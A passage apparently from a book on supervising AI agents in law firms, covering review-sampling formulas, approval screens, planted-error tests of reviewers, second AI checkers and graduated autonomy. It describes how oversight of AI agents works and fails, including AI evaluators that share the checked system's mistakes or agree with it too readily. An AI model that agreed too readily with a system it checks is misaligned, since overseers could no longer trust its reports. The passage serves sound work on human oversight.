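Here h is the expected harm from one unreviewed act, and β measures how much that harm grows as the unreviewed share rises. In the book's low-stakes example, h is a third of r. If the harm did not grow, it would be best to review nothing. When that growth is included, a* is 0.78, so the firm should review about a fifth of the acts. The formula assumes that a reviewer catches everything, and few firms could measure β. Still, the formula gives another reason to keep sampling low-stakes acts.

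Whoever saves money by skipping a review may not bear the resulting loss. A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the $200 if it skips the settlement review. If it expects clients to recover only a tenth of such losses from it, the review is worth $1,440 in total but only $144 to the firm, so the firm would skip it. Hourly billing can instead encourage unnecessary reviews, because the client pays for each one whether or not it helps. L should therefore include the client's whole loss, and the client should know which acts nobody will check beforehand.

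### What the approver should see

An approval request should show what will happen if the reviewer approves it. For a counter-offer, it should show the email exactly as the hotel will receive it, including the address and attachments, and put the amount next to the supplier's limit. It should also list anything important that has arrived since the supplier set that limit, such as an engineer's report.

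Filevine's rule for drafts is that every claim needs a link to its source document, and that lawyers shouldn't use output they can't check with a click. Links don't reveal omissions, but Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* describes a contract check that helps with those. It marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing, and quotes the wording beside the company's own position. The "missing" label could alert a lawyer that a contract doesn't exclude lost profits, if somebody put that exclusion in the company's list of expected clauses.

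The reviewer's options also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let the user approve, edit or reject. A lawyer who can correct 12% to 8% in a letter has less reason to let the error pass than one who must reject the letter and start again. The system could also request approval less often. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected whole plans far more often than individual steps, so a lawyer might be asked to approve the plan for a negotiation and then each offer, but not the searches in between.

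### Testing the approvers

Reid and colleagues would measure the catch rate by planting errors and by having someone re-examine past cases without time pressure and compare the results with what reviewers caught during normal work. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the system must stop it from leaving the office.

Choosing good errors is difficult. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten academic papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too basic, and the models found the errors at once. Making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. A law firm could similarly delete the limit on liability from a contract instead of misspelling a case name.

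A firm might find rates like those in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 40% of the errors where the system had missed something and 51% of those where it had reported something that wasn't there. If lawyers checked 1,000 letters containing 20 errors at the overall rates, they would catch about 9 bad letters and query 98 good ones. The time spent on those 98 belongs in r.

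Small tests give only rough estimates. A lawyer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors scores 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That result is enough to justify approving the $80,000 settlement, but not to rank two lawyers or tell whether a new screen layout has helped.

To detect an overload as it happens, which planted errors can't do, Reid and colleagues would also track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers look at each one, and how often they overrule the system. If the load passes a set limit, the firm should slow the agent down, pause its less urgent work, or add reviewers.

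### When a second AI check helps

A second AI system can read every draft without getting tired. If it catches 60% of errors and the lawyer independently catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%, but if both miss the same errors, they catch only 60%.

A checker catches far more errors when it can look up the source. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one AI model checked short financial briefs, some of which contained a single wrong figure, such as a number from another quarter. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the companies' accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. A checker that can open the supplier's contract should therefore be much better at finding a wrong interest rate than one that sees only the letter. The test involved figures that are either right or wrong, so it is weaker evidence about a checker's ability to spot a poor argument.

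Using a different model also helps. The models in the peer review test caught surprisingly different errors, so together they found more than any one of them would have. But Reid and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator can make the same mistakes as the system it checks, or agree with it too readily. Two models will also both miss the sales manager's phone call if it isn't in the file they read. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that cross-checking by several models reduces errors without eliminating them. Human checks can fail in succession too. *Flow-by-Flow* describes invented cases that got past the lawyer who filed them and then past the trial judge, who relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside.

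An AI checker is also a poor basis for deciding which drafts a person reads. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food-benefit payments. When the AI caught every AI-detectable error, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. Combining the flags with ordinary review brought 25 to the target, even when the AI caught only 60% of those errors, because ordinary review also finds errors in unflagged cases. A lawyer should therefore read some letters that passed the AI check as well as those that failed.

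### Widening and narrowing permissions

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals once it has shown that it is reliable. The approval rule can set the threshold for reliability. With the figures above, reading every routine letter is worthwhile only if more than 5% of them contain a serious error. The firm could start with prior approval and switch to sampling once it has good evidence that the rate is lower. At the usual 95% confidence level, 59 letters in a row without a serious error would be enough, provided the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would need 99 apparently clean letters.

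For the settlement, the threshold is one error in 240. The firm would need about 720 acceptances without an error to rule out a higher error rate, and few firms settle that many similar cases before the software company replaces the model. Prior approval for large settlements will therefore probably remain the better choice for a long time, even if the agent is very good.

A firm should be quicker to restrict what an AI tool may do without prior approval than to expand it. After a serious error, a new model, a changed template or a fall in the share of planted errors caught, the firm should require prior approval for the action again until it has retested it. Any expansion should apply only to similar work.

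Garfield, for example, plans to move from full checks to sampling. The SRA said claims would get greater oversight in the launch phase, and the Law Gazette noted that the founder's personal checks would not be viable if the service took off. The system has real-time analytics, according to Legal Futures, but the firm hasn't published the error rate at which it would switch to sampling. Without a figure set in advance, growing volume could lead the firm to end full checks before the evidence justifies it.

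### Controls in products and firm policies

Legal software already includes many of these controls. Blockchain News reports that when a Harvey user asks to share work outside the firm, the request goes to an administrator, who sees the requester, the material, the recipient and the level of access. A timestamped log records approvals and denials. Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) describes Mixus, whose agents take instructions by email and return work such as marked-up contracts, with firm-level approval workflows. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* (2026) describes limited permissions, audit trails and helper agents that each do one narrow job, such as checking a citation. In Anthropic's desktop legal tools, lawyers approve outputs before the work continues.

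Firm policies are usually less specific. Texas Bar Practice's *AI Acceptable Use Policy for Law Firms* (2025), a model policy, forbids using AI to generate legal advice or filings without a lawyer's review, or to predict case outcomes without professional oversight. North Carolina Bar Association's *Beyond the Ban* repeats a traffic-light scheme from the legal AI company Casemark that prohibits automated decisions about client outcomes. A firm that adopts either text still has to decide which lawyer reviews what, how much time the reviewer gets, and what happens when the reviewer is away.

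The published evidence that such controls work is mostly about speed. Employees at Anthropic run marketing drafts through a tool that labels problems as low, medium or high risk before the company's lawyers read them. Reviews that took two to three days now take 24 hours, and lawyers still read every blog post. The time needed to draft a privacy assessment fell from about two hours to thirty minutes. Anthropic sells the software, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The figures also don't measure whether the lawyers now miss more or fewer problems.

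Anthropic also suggests that firms judge a pilot partly by how often lawyers keep Claude's draft without a meaningful rewrite. That share will rise if the drafts improve, but also if the lawyers stop reading carefully. A firm could tell which is happening by planting errors in the drafts throughout the pilot. If lawyers keep more drafts and still catch as many planted errors, the drafts have probably improved. If they catch fewer, the firm should restore the earlier checks before giving the agent any new tasks.
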